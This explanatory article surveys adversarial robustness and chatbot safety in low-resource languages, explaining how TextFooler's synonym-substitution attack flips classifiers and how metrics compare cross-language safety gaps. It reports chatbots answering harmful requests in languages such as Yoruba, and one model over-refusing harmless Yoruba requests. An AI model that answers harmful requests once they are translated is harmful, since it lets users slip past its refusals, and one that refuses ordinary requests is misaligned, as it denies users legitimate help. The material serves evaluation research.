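# Robustness of Language Technology in Low-Resource Languages

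## What are robustness and low-resource languages?

In language technology, robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly when its input changes, by accident or on purpose, in ways that should not matter. For example, a spam filter that catches a message should still catch it if the sender misspells a word. A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few language tools, however many people speak it. English, which has a great deal of both, is a high-resource language. The two topics are related because developers mostly test their systems in English and then offer them to people who write in hundreds of other languages. A system can be robust in one language and fail easily in another, which tests in English alone would not reveal.

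### Classifiers and chatbots

Research on the subject deals with two kinds of system. The first, the text classifier, assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", or the topic of a news item. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a language model, a program that has learned the patterns of one or many languages from a large body of text. Fine-tuning means training the model further on labelled examples of a single task. Lent (2025) did this for 70 languages in *Beyond Weaponization*. One of the study's two datasets, SIB200, has 701 short texts for training and 204 for testing in each language, which the classifier must sort into seven topics. Popular English datasets for similar experiments have between 25,000 and 560,000 training texts. Scoring is simple because each label is either right or wrong.

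A chatbot writes free text in reply to almost any request. After the main training run, developers put it through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Mustafa and Wu (2026) point out in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that most of the data for this stage is in English. Some products add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of the chatbot. Grading a chatbot takes more judgement than grading a classifier. With thousands of answers in dozens of languages to grade, researchers often use another language model, known as a model judge.

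### Perturbations and adversarial examples

A perturbation is a small change to a text, such as a typo or a synonym, that does not change its correct label or answer. For a text x with correct label y, a classifier predicts a label F(x). The perturbed text x* is an adversarial example if someone chose the perturbation to cause a mistake, and the classifier labels x correctly (F(x) = y) but x* incorrectly (F(x*) ≠ y).

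The definition has two conditions. The classifier must have been right before the perturbation, because a perturbation cannot cause an error that already existed, and the perturbation must keep the meaning the same. Suppose a classifier correctly marks the restaurant review "the waiter was rude" as negative. Marking "the waiter was impolite" as positive would be an error, but marking "the waiter was polite" as positive would be correct because the meaning has changed.

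What counts as a small change varies with the writing system. Deleting a random letter from an English word looks like an ordinary typo. In Chinese, Lent notes, deleting a character can change the meaning of the sentence, and a more natural error comes from getting a tone wrong. Arabic typos typically involve diacritics, and removing or swapping letters at the edge of a word can leave a combination that Arabic does not allow. Tests with synonyms pose a similar difficulty. In English, researchers check that a substitute fits the grammar with a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Lent found readily available taggers for only 45 of the 70 languages, so used none and had people check samples of the perturbed texts instead. It is therefore hardest to ensure that meaning stays the same in languages with the fewest tools.

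### Why accuracy and robustness differ

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a system gets right. Attack success rate is the share of the inputs a classifier first got right that it gets wrong after perturbation. As long as no perturbation turns a wrong answer into a right one, the second follows from the first:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy after perturbation ÷ clean accuracy)

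In a hypothetical example, a classifier is tested on 100 texts in each of two languages. In language A, it gets 90 right before perturbation and 81 after. It loses 9 of its 90 correct answers, an attack success rate of 10%. In language B, it gets 70 right before perturbation and 49 after. It loses 21 of 70, an attack success rate of 30%.

The accuracy gap between the languages is 20 points before any perturbation, which reflects how well the classifier learned the task in each language. The robustness gap is the difference in the share of correct answers lost under perturbation, which is a tenth in A and three tenths in B. If the classifier had been as robust in B as in A, its accuracy in B would have fallen from 70 to 63. The further drop from 63 to 49 comes from its greater fragility in B. Someone who saw only the final scores, 81 and 49, could not separate this drop from the effect of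 the lower starting accuracy.

The two gaps can even point in opposite directions. A classifier that gets 60 texts right in a language C, and 57 after perturbation, has an attack success rate of 5%. It is worse than the classifier in language A at the task and more robust. (There are several ways to turn such differences into a single figure for comparing languages, and they do not always agree.)

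### Three kinds of robustness

Robustness to natural variation concerns differences that occur in writing without anyone trying to make the system fail, such as typos, regional spellings and dialect words. It also covers code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation or a sentence. Mustafa and Wu describe multilingual communication and dialect mixing as common features of everyday language in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, so a test on tidy text in one standard language leaves out much of what people there write. In a language without settled spelling, the same word may have several forms in ordinary use. The natural measure is the system's average performance on text with this kind of variation.

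Robustness to deliberate perturbation is how well a system works when an opponent searches for a change to the text that makes the system fail. The opponent usually cannot see inside the model and can only submit texts and observe the results. Because the search stops when it finds a change that works, the outcome is closer to the worst case than to the average. A classifier can handle nearly every typo people make and still have a high attack success rate, so a figure from random typos in one language is not comparable with a figure from a deliberate search in another.

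Robustness of refusal applies to chatbots. The change that should not matter is often the language, so a chatbot that refuses a request in English should also refuse it in Swahili. The basic measure is the unsafe-response rate, often called the jailbreak success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a chatbot answers instead of refusing. This rate can be very misleading on its own, because a chatbot that refused every request would score zero, the best possible score. Refusal selectivity corrects for this by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones.

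In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) show how much the correction can matter. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 22.9% in Swahili, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, against 9.0% in Swahili. Its selectivity was therefore only 3.7 points in Yoruba, where it hardly distinguished the two kinds of request, compared with 13.9 in Swahili and 89.1 in English. Without the correction, its safeguards would look almost twice as strong in Yoruba as in Swahili.

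### How researchers classify languages by resources

The best-known scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which begins by comparing two official languages, X and Y, with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. X has 2 million Wikipedia articles and Y has 5,500. Two large catalogues of language data, LDC and ELRA, list 69 items for X and 2 for Y.

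To describe such differences generally, Joshi and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes using two counts. The first is the number of labelled datasets in those catalogues, meaning collections of examples to which people have attached the right answers. Each dataset counts once, whatever its size. They reason that adding up examples across tasks would mislead, since a translation system needs millions while a question-answering system can manage with about a hundred thousand. The second count is the number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for unlabelled text, which language models can also learn from.

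| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

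Languages in class 0 have almost no labelled or unlabelled data. Class 1 has some unlabelled text but almost no labelled data, and class 2 has a few labelled datasets. Class 3 has a strong web presence but too little labelled data. Class 4 has about as much unlabelled text as class 5 but less labelled data. Classes 0 and 1 contain 97% of the languages counted and have about 2 billion speakers. More than 7,000 languages exist, so most are not on the scale.

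There is also no agreed point on the scale where "low-resource" ends. In one analysis, Joshi and colleagues compared classes 0 to 2, which have "limited or no data resources", with classes 3 to 5. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) interprets the taxonomy as placing most low-resourced languages in classes 0 to 3, which would include Indonesian and Hebrew. It also argues for revising the classes based on how much text each language has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a major source of training text for language models.

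Aziz and colleagues classify languages directly by their share of Common Crawl. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. Their low tier consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They chose this measure, which they call "a coarse resource proxy", because developers of language models seldom publish how much of each language they used in training. According to Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation, the software that labels the archive's pages by language can recognise only 160 languages. The rest have no measured share and presumably belong in the low tier.

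### Where the definitions disagree

Hindi has about 609 million speakers, including those who learned it as a second language. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which restates the six classes, gives Hindi as an example of class 4, the second highest. Aziz and colleagues place it in the medium tier by share of Common Crawl. Its standing is lower still by number of websites, with less than 0.1% of sites using Hindi (W3Techs, *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by site elements*, 2026) and 49.5% using English (W3Techs, *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 2026). In *IndicJR*, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for chatbot safety in 12 South Asian languages, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) describe Hindi's Wikipedia presence as "very high" but rate it low-resource compared with English for safety evaluation.

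Part of the disagreement is about the point of comparison. Almost any language looks low-resource next to English, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give all 12 of their languages the same rating, although they also call Hindi better-resourced than Odia or Nepali. *IndicSafe* (2026) makes the same comparison with English for the same 12 languages. Such a rating fairly describes how far these languages are behind English in resources, but it can't be used to rank the 12 among themselves.

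The other part is what is scarce. Mustafa and Wu distinguish shortages of training text, of tests made for the language, and of institutions and people to build them. A language can have one shortage without the others. Hindi has a good deal of text, but *IndicJR* finds safety tests for it lacking. The amount of text is probably the more useful measure for explaining why a model performs badly in a language, while the supply of tests matters more for judging how much anyone knows about its performance there.

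Researchers do not agree on what "low-resource" means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers on such languages and found definitions based on politics and money, speakers and experts, data and software, and how much say a community has in the technology built for it. Lack of labelled data was the most frequent criterion, at 39.8%. Some papers in the wider search instead used the term for tasks with few labelled examples, or for experiments that imitated scarcity by withholding data from a language with plenty of it.

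The number of speakers does not determine how well resourced a language is. In the *IndicJR* figures, Punjabi has about 150 million speakers and Tamil about 86 million, yet Tamil has the stronger Wikipedia presence. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000. Both are in class 1, but *The Zeno's Paradox* reports that Cherokee ranks higher for digital support. Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers but less than 0.5% of web content, according to Roy and Roy (2026) in *Structural Silence*. They call its position in the taxonomy intermediate. Joshi and colleagues' own chart puts it in class 3, while slides on the taxonomy from ACM IKDD, an Indian data-science association, put it in class 4. Mustafa and Wu say that researchers commonly class it as low-resource.

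A language's position can also change, so a label from 2020 may no longer be accurate in 2026. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers the word "low-resourced" because it describes a state that a language may leave, as Arabic has done after years of added effort.

Which languages a study counts as low-resource affects its results. In the experiment by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused an average of 28.8% of harmful requests across the six low-resource languages, and 66.3% in Hindi. *IndicJR* rates Hindi as low-resource, and doing the same here would raise the low-resource average to 34.2% without any change in the model.

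## Why is most of this research done on English?

The most detailed count of the imbalance is in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, by Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025). They searched for papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language technology. They then labelled nearly 300 papers by hand for topic and language, checking the datasets when a paper named no language. About 28% of the papers were not about the safety of language models, which left a little over 200 to analyse. To check the labels, pairs of annotators independently labelled samples of 20 papers. Their agreement was 0.96 out of 1 on which languages a paper covered and about 0.8 on the other questions.

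English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Some of that increase comes from the growth of the field. If three quarters of papers are English-only, the surplus is 10 among 20 papers and 100 among 200. The two figures therefore show that other languages did not catch up, but they are weaker evidence of whether those languages' share of papers fell.

Chinese came second, with about a tenth as much research as English. It appeared mostly in papers that covered several languages, as did Arabic and Spanish. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. Yong and colleagues found a few exceptions, such as studies of disinformation in Bulgarian and offensive language in Nepali. Most papers on every topic covered only English, by the widest margins in safety training and in attempts to get past refusals. There was almost no work on privacy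 and policy in other languages.

The survey also recorded whether each paper named the language studied. Every paper that covered a language other than English, or several languages, did so, but 50.6% of the English-only papers never mentioned English.

Choosing ACL venues probably makes the imbalance look smaller than it is, since the team picked them as the most linguistically diverse in the field and left out the big machine-learning conferences. The keyword search could make it look larger, because a paper on detecting hate speech in Hindi may never use the word "safety" and would then be missing from the count.

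Other counts give a similar picture, though they measure different things. The closest to robustness is in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), which examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against language systems and defences against those attacks. English was among the languages in 97% of the papers. The papers covered 22 languages in total, but 16 of those appeared in only one paper each, and two papers accounted for 14 of the 16. Lent and colleagues judged that only one paper dealt with a truly low-resource language, Tibetan. Swahili, also in the sample, would count as low-resource under Aziz and colleagues' looser definition. For datasets, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were entirely in English.

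Companies' own reports have the same gap. Yong and colleagues found published system reports for 24 of the top models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Of these models, 20 supported many languages, but the reports for only 5 described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) in several languages. The other companies may have done such work without reporting it, but their users have no way to know.

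### What a standard test needs

Part of the reason is that many robustness tests depend on language tools that exist for English and few other languages. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such test, TextFooler, as a baseline for text classifiers, and many later studies use it. The program replaces words in a text with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. From the classifier, it needs only the label and confidence for each text it submits. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, from 97.0% to 6.6%, an attack success rate of 93%, while changing an average of 13.9% of the words.

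TextFooler begins by working out which words matter most to the classifier. It deletes each word in turn and measures the fall in confidence. If the label stays the same, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = P(correct label | whole text) − P(correct label | text without w)

If deleting a word changes the label, the word's importance is the drop in confidence in the old label plus the rise in confidence in the new one. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "the waiter was rude" is a negative review, but only 30% confident once "rude" is deleted. With two possible labels, its confidence in "positive" has risen from 10% to 70%, so the importance of "rude" is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

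TextFooler needs little beyond the classifier itself to rank words. It then uses ready-made English lists to remove stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", from the ranking because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. Most languages have no such list, so when Lent adapted TextFooler for 70 languages, the new version left this filter out and could replace any word.

The program next looks for synonyms, starting with the most important word. It uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for related words. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with a maximum of 1. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the closest words that score at least 0.7. The original program uses English-only vectors designed specifically for finding synonyms. Lent substituted FastText, a collection of general-purpose vectors for 157 languages, and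 lowered the threshold to 0.6. General-purpose vectors are less suited to finding synonyms because they reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "polite" and "rude" appear in similar contexts.

TextFooler discards any candidate replacement that is a different part of speech from the original word, so a noun can only be replaced by another noun. Lent dropped this check for all 70 languages because of the shortage of part-of-speech taggers.

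The last check compares the whole sentence before and after each candidate replacement. The original program does this with a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and discards versions that are too different. If any remaining version changes the classifier's label, the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. Sentence encoders were unavailable for most of the 70 languages, so Lent skipped this check too and kept the first version that changed the label.

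Only the search itself remains, with weaker synonyms and none of the original quality controls. To find out how much that mattered, Lent asked a native or highly proficient speaker of each of eight languages to judge ten pairs of original and altered texts. In 75 of the 80 pairs, the original label was still correct for the altered text. But only 36% of the altered texts were both fluent and grammatical, and the speakers reported wrong inflections, stray noise and some antonyms.

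Scores from the adapted program are not comparable with published scores from the original because the adapted program makes fewer checks and so allows more replacements. Some of the texts that fool the classifier would also look odd to a person. Comparisons among the 70 languages are more reliable because Lent used the same reduced procedure for all of them, including English. However, FastText's vectors are probably less accurate for languages with less training text, and ten pairs in each of eight languages are too few to show whether the share of valid texts varies between languages.

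Other ways of generating test texts are limited by the same shortage. Programs that rewrite whole phrases are trained on large, varied collections of text. Newer methods use a language model to write the altered versions, but Lent notes that such models are weak in low-resource languages. Researchers usually turn to machine translation instead, and a single translation model covered all 70 languages. In the same experiment, however, a translation-based test caused far fewer errors than the synonym search, so researchers who rely on translation alone may underestimate how fragile a classifier is.

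### Small datasets and different scripts

A test also needs labelled text. Yelp has 560,000 training texts, about 800 times as many as SIB200's 701. The other dataset in the 70-language experiment, Taxi1500, has 860 training texts per language, all from the Bible. English texts in SIB200 average 21 words, while Yelp reviews average 152, so a word-substitution program has many more places to change a review.

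The shortage affects measurement as much as training. Lent had an average of 134 correctly classified texts to perturb for each language and model, while Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 test texts from each English dataset. If the true rate is 50%, sampling error alone can move a result based on 134 texts by about 8 points in either direction, compared with 3 points for 1,000 texts. To compensate, Lent trained more than 3,000 classifiers and averaged over three runs of each. This works for comparing groups of languages, but it helps much less in getting a reliable figure for a single language such as Yoruba, because extra runs add no new Yoruba texts.

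Tests based on typos require no synonyms or taggers, but researchers have mostly built them one script at a time because realistic typos differ between Latin, Chinese and Arabic script, as described earlier. Chinese characters, unlike letters, normally have meanings of their own, so programs that imitate Chinese typos swap characters that sound or look alike, which requires data on pronunciation and shape. The Tibetan study among the 80 security papers also needed its own method.

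*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) takes a more general approach with MulTypo, a program that generates typos based on each language's keyboard layout and how people place their fingers when they type. Keyboard layouts are much easier to find than sentence encoders, so this may be one of the simpler ways to extend robustness tests to new languages. Both small and large models performed noticeably worse on text with these typos.

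### Habit, reviewing, money and people

Missing tools can't be the whole explanation. Chinese has synonym databases and typo tests, yet it received about a tenth as much safety research as English. Chatbot tests need neither synonym vectors nor taggers, yet the gap was particularly wide for these tests in the survey by Yong and colleagues.

The best-documented of the other causes is the habit of treating English as the default. *Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022) classified the 461 papers given as talks at the main ACL conference in 2021 and found that 69.4% used only English. The share was 90.5% for dialogue systems and 100% for sentiment analysis, the task of telling positive texts from negative ones, even though people express sentiment differently in different languages.

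Ruder and colleagues argue that the field has a standard experiment, in which a researcher trains a familiar model on English data and tries to raise its accuracy. A new paper usually changes one part of this experiment and keeps the rest so that others can compare the results. Work on fairness therefore tends to use English, while work on other languages tends to measure only accuracy. Fewer than 1% of the 461 papers they counted combined any two of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability (the study of how models reach their answers). They did not count robustness as a topic, but the same reasoning applies, because a new attack or defence has to be compared with published scores, and nearly all of those are for English datasets. The English-only papers that never name their language are further evidence that researchers take English for granted.

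Reviewers may reinforce the focus on English. The guidelines for ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles submissions to the field's main conferences, list 14 lazy reasons for criticising a paper. One is that the method was tested only on a language other than English, so it may not generalise. *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reviewer who had "doubts about other languages" because the evaluation used only German. The same objection applies to English-only papers, half of which do not mention the language.

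It is less clear how often this happens. Lazy criticisms of all kinds made up 24.3% of the problems authors reported with their reviews at ACL's 2023 conference, but there is no separate figure for criticisms about language. In the dataset by Purkayastha and colleagues, the most common type was an unjustified demand for extra experiments, followed by complaints about novelty and writing quality.

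Reviewers who know the language are also hard to find. ACL (2023) reported that, although it tried to match reviewers to papers partly by language, only 63.58% of the reviews of papers on languages other than English came from someone competent in the language. More than a third of these reviews therefore came from people who could not have judged whether the example texts were natural or the labels correct.

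Yong and colleagues found that safety papers on a single language other than English were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear in a workshop instead of a main conference. They take this as a sign that such papers face a higher barrier at conferences, and suspect that reviewers prefer studies of many languages to studies of one. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey doesn't include rejected papers, so it can't show whether conferences are harder to get into or researchers prefer workshops on their own subject.

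Most of the evidence on annotators and funding comes from people who work in the field. For *Building Better*, Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024) surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners with experience of more than 70 medium- and low-resource languages. Respondents reported that Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, the websites where researchers usually hire people to label data, have too few speakers of these languages, so researchers turn to personal contacts and volunteer communities, which is slower and easier to abuse. More than 67% said that at least once they had not received proper credit for their work, such as payment or authorship.

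Some respondents also described a lack of funding, which they linked to the "low prestige" of certain languages. They raised this in written comments, and Ousidhoum and colleagues don't report how many people did so or how much money is missing. Everyone in the survey worked on under-served languages, so their answers can't be compared with those of researchers who work on English. I am more confident about the annotator shortage than the funding shortage, because a lack of annotators is easy to observe and has an obvious effect on robustness research. In a language without good automatic checks, only a speaker can confirm that an altered text has kept its meaning. The speakers who judged texts for Lent covered only 8 of the 70 languages.

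Lent and colleagues also point to an ethical obstacle. Researchers on low-resource languages increasingly seek consent from the community that speaks the language, while security researchers generally don't ask permission to test software on their own machines. Publishing the weaknesses of systems in a small language without consulting its speakers could harm or alienate them, but waiting for consent leaves the weaknesses in place for anyone to find. No one knows how many studies this dilemma has delayed or prevented.

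Ajao (2026), in *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI*, argues that African languages lack resources because institutions failed to support them. In this account, colonial governments favoured European languages in schools, administration and publishing, which determined what people later archived and digitised. The argument is historical and doesn't measure how much each cause contributes to today's gap. But it helps explain why languages with tens of millions of speakers have so little text online, which a purely technical account takes as given.

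The causes also reinforce one another. Few people test a language that has no tools, and there is little demand for tools when few people test the language. The default to English has the strongest quantitative evidence, and the lack of tools and annotators is well documented. Bias in reviewing certainly occurs, but nobody has measured its effect on what gets published. The evidence that funding is a cause comes from testimony.

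### Is the area still neglected in late 2026?

The count by Yong and colleagues ends in 2024. They hoped that a repeat a year later would look better, and there are signs that it would. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) is a systematic review of research on chatbot safety in these languages. Database searches returned about 1,500 records, or 1,300 without duplicates, and a keyword filter reduced these to 242. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then screened them against written criteria and kept 70, and the team confirmed that it had not excluded any useful studies. The team read those 70 and kept 50.

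The figure of 1,500 includes a great deal of irrelevant material, and the figure of 50 depends on strict criteria, so neither measures the size of the field. The team excluded studies of English alone, papers without experiments, and work on older models unconnected to large language models. They searched only for papers written in English, and acknowledge that they may have missed research published locally. The 50 studies can't be compared with the roughly 200 in the earlier survey, which used different sources and rules.

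Researchers no longer ignore the safety of chatbots outside English. Of the 52 works that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, 42 are from 2025 or 2026. They include safety tests for Kazakh, Indonesian and a dozen South Asian languages, and guard models for Southeast Asia. More papers have appeared since. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026) compares the downsides of safety training across languages, and *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (October 2026) is about using translation to extend safety tests to more languages.

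The argument that the area is still neglected is based on how unevenly this work is spread across languages. Lemofouet and colleagues discuss only three safety benchmarks for African languages, and call the continent's languages substantially under-represented compared with those of other regions. Some of the new work is on languages that have always had plenty of text. For instance, *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) provides a test and a guard model for Taiwanese Mandarin. These are needed because a test made for mainland China or translated from English will miss local harms, but they do little for Hausa or Igbo.

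Many languages still lack the groundwork for this research. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) assesses which African languages could support a safety benchmark. It considers the amount of text, how well current models perform, the number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. African languages account for less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English, compared with 13.3% for Russian. Azime and colleagues judged 58 languages worth ranking and put the rest of Africa's more than 2,000 languages directly into the lowest category, "foundational support needed".

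A readiness score measures how prepared a language is for a benchmark, not whether it has one, and it can be self-fulfilling. If researchers start with the languages that have the most text, the best model performance and a government policy, the languages where systems are most likely to fail will come last. However, a benchmark in a language that current models can barely process might reveal little about safety, since the models would fail at everything. With few annotators and little money, researchers have to prioritize some languages over others.

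Text classifiers have received less of the new attention than chatbots. The 2025 experiment on 70 languages was, according to Lent, the first to study the security of low- and medium-resource languages for their own sake, and most of the 70 had never been included in a security test. The August 2026 review was not designed to find such work. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) shows that research on robustness outside English continues, but it could build on existing Arabic language models, synonym methods and studies of spam filters. Spam filters and content classifiers for smaller languages remain largely untested.

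## How is a robustness gap between languages expressed as a number?

Testing a system in several languages gives a failure rate for each language. To compare how evenly two systems perform across languages, researchers have to reduce each system's rates to a single number, and how they calculate that number can change which system ranks as more even. For example, suppose two chatbots each receive the same 100 harmful requests in English and in a low-resource language, L.

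| Number of requests | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer in English | 10 | 50 |
| Unsafe answer in L | 35 | 55 |
| Safe in English, unsafe in L | 27 | 10 |
| Unsafe in English, safe in L | 2 | 5 |

Chatbot A is safer in both languages. Even so, B looks better on several common measures of the difference between them.

### The absolute gap and the ratio

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

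absolute gap = unsafe-response rate in L − unsafe-response rate in English

The gap is 25 points for A and 5 for B. Some researchers instead subtract the refusal rate in the other language from the rate in English, so that a positive number still means worse behaviour outside English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) does this for Somali.

Subtracting one score from another doesn't show the starting level. B has a small gap because it already fails half the time in English. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, found the same pattern in real models. The only ones with a small gap between their best and worst languages were weak overall.

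A gap can also be negative, for more than one reason. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, a gap of 23 points. Another model, Aya 101, had a gap of −35 points, which the study attributes to very poor comprehension of Yoruba, since a model that can't understand a harmful request can do little to fulfil it. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Grok had its highest unsafe-response rate in English and its lowest in Bengali, but poor comprehension did not explain such reversals. Only 2.2% of replies showed a failure to understand, and after a correction for these, the unsafe-response rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in every low-resource language.

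The ratio divides instead of subtracting:

ratio = unsafe-response rate in L ÷ unsafe-response rate in English

The ratio is 3.5 for A and 1.1 for B. A ratio draws attention to changes in rare failures, such as a rise from 1% to 5%, which looks minor when expressed as a gap of 4 points. The two measures can rank differences in opposite orders. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested small open models on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of requests in English and 9.1% in Polish, a gap of 7.2 points and a ratio of 4.8. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 9.6% in English and 23.4% in Korean, a larger gap of 13.8 points but a smaller ratio of 2.4.

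Ratios become unstable when the English rate is low. Llama's English rate of 1.9% is 11 answers out of 572, and four fewer would have raised the Polish ratio from under 5 to over 7. If the English rate is zero, the ratio is undefined. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and between 5 and 8 in each of five other languages, so those gaps can be expressed only by subtraction.

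A ratio also depends on whether it counts failures or successes. Llama was almost five times as likely to give an unsafe answer in Polish as in English, but its rate of safe answers was 98.1% in English and 90.9% in Polish, a relative decrease of 7%. Either ratio is hard to interpret without the two underlying rates.

### Relative drops and conditioned failure rates

For text classifiers, researchers usually compare attack success rates, meaning the accuracy lost under attack divided by clean accuracy. The robustness gap for a language is the rate in that language minus the rate in English.

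Dividing by clean accuracy does not make languages fully comparable. Suppose a classifier sorts texts into seven equally common topics, and a test adds random typos. Even if the typos make every text unreadable, guessing will get about 14% right. A classifier that starts at 90% can therefore lose up to 84% of its accuracy, while one that starts at 30% can lose only about 52%. The weaker classifier may look sturdier because it has less to lose. (A deliberate search for errors can push accuracy below the level of guessing, so this limit does not apply to it.)

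A similar measure for chatbots counts only the requests that the system handled safely in English:

conditioned failure rate = requests safe in English but unsafe in L ÷ requests safe in English

This is 27 ÷ 90, or 30%, for A and 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, for B. The measure isolates failures that appear when the language changes, so it is useful for studying whether safeguards carry over. But it leaves out the 45 requests that B answers unsafely in both languages, which matter just as much to anyone harmed by the answers. It also ignores requests that go from unsafe to safe. The absolute gap includes these, so A's 25 points are 27 new failures minus 2 improvements.

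Conditioning also means that each chatbot is scored on a slightly different set of requests. A's score is based on 90 requests and B's on 50, and B's 50 may be the most blatant ones, which are easier to refuse in any language. Researchers could instead use only the requests that both chatbots handled safely in English, which might give a different ranking. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages and found average conditioned failure rates between 21.9% and 44.4%. Nine of the ten models changed rank when three methods of conditioning were applied to the same answers.

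### Averages and worst cases

When a system is tested in more than two languages, researchers often report its average score across them. The worst-case score is its score in the language where it does worst. Yong and colleagues reprint both for three chatbots from 2023. Higher scores mean more harmless answers. These models are long out of date, but their scores show how much the choice between average and worst case matters.

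| Chatbot (2023) | Average | Worst case | Average minus worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.56 | 62.6 | 22.96 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.17 | 70.1 | 12.07 |
| Vicuna | 69.32 | 18.4 | 50.92 |

ChatGPT has the best average, while PaLM-2 has the best worst case and the smallest difference between the two. Vicuna is last on all three measures, and it scores 18 in its worst language despite averaging 69. How uneven Vicuna looks compared with ChatGPT depends on how the gap is calculated. In points, Vicuna's difference between average and worst case is more than twice ChatGPT's. But the two are about equally uneven when scores are measured by how far they fall short of 100, since the shortfall in the worst language is 2.7 times the average shortfall for Vicuna and 2.6 times for ChatGPT.

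The ranking of the small open models also reverses between the average and the worst case. Across the 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, the average unsafe-response rate was 13.8% for Llama and 18.8% for Qwen. Both did worst in Yoruba, where Llama's rate was 82.9% and Qwen's was 74.0%.

An average depends heavily on which languages it includes. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares the safety scores of 14 models in English with their scores across four languages, and finds a mean drop of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (excluding two models with perfect scores). But English is one of the four, which makes the difference smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four, so its average in the other three must have been about 0.49. The two models with perfect scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, show no gap on this test but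 might show one on harder requests or in other languages.

Averaging over models causes a different problem, because one model with many violations can raise the figure for a whole language. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that operate software tools, therefore compares each of 30 models with itself across languages. With neutral instructions, 18 models broke the rules more often in Hindi than in English, 8 broke them less often and 4 equally often. These counts don't show how large each difference was. They also depend on the set-up. With neutral instructions, 22 of the 30 models did worse in Spanish than in English, but only 10 did with instructions that stressed ethics, partly because many models then had no violations in either language.

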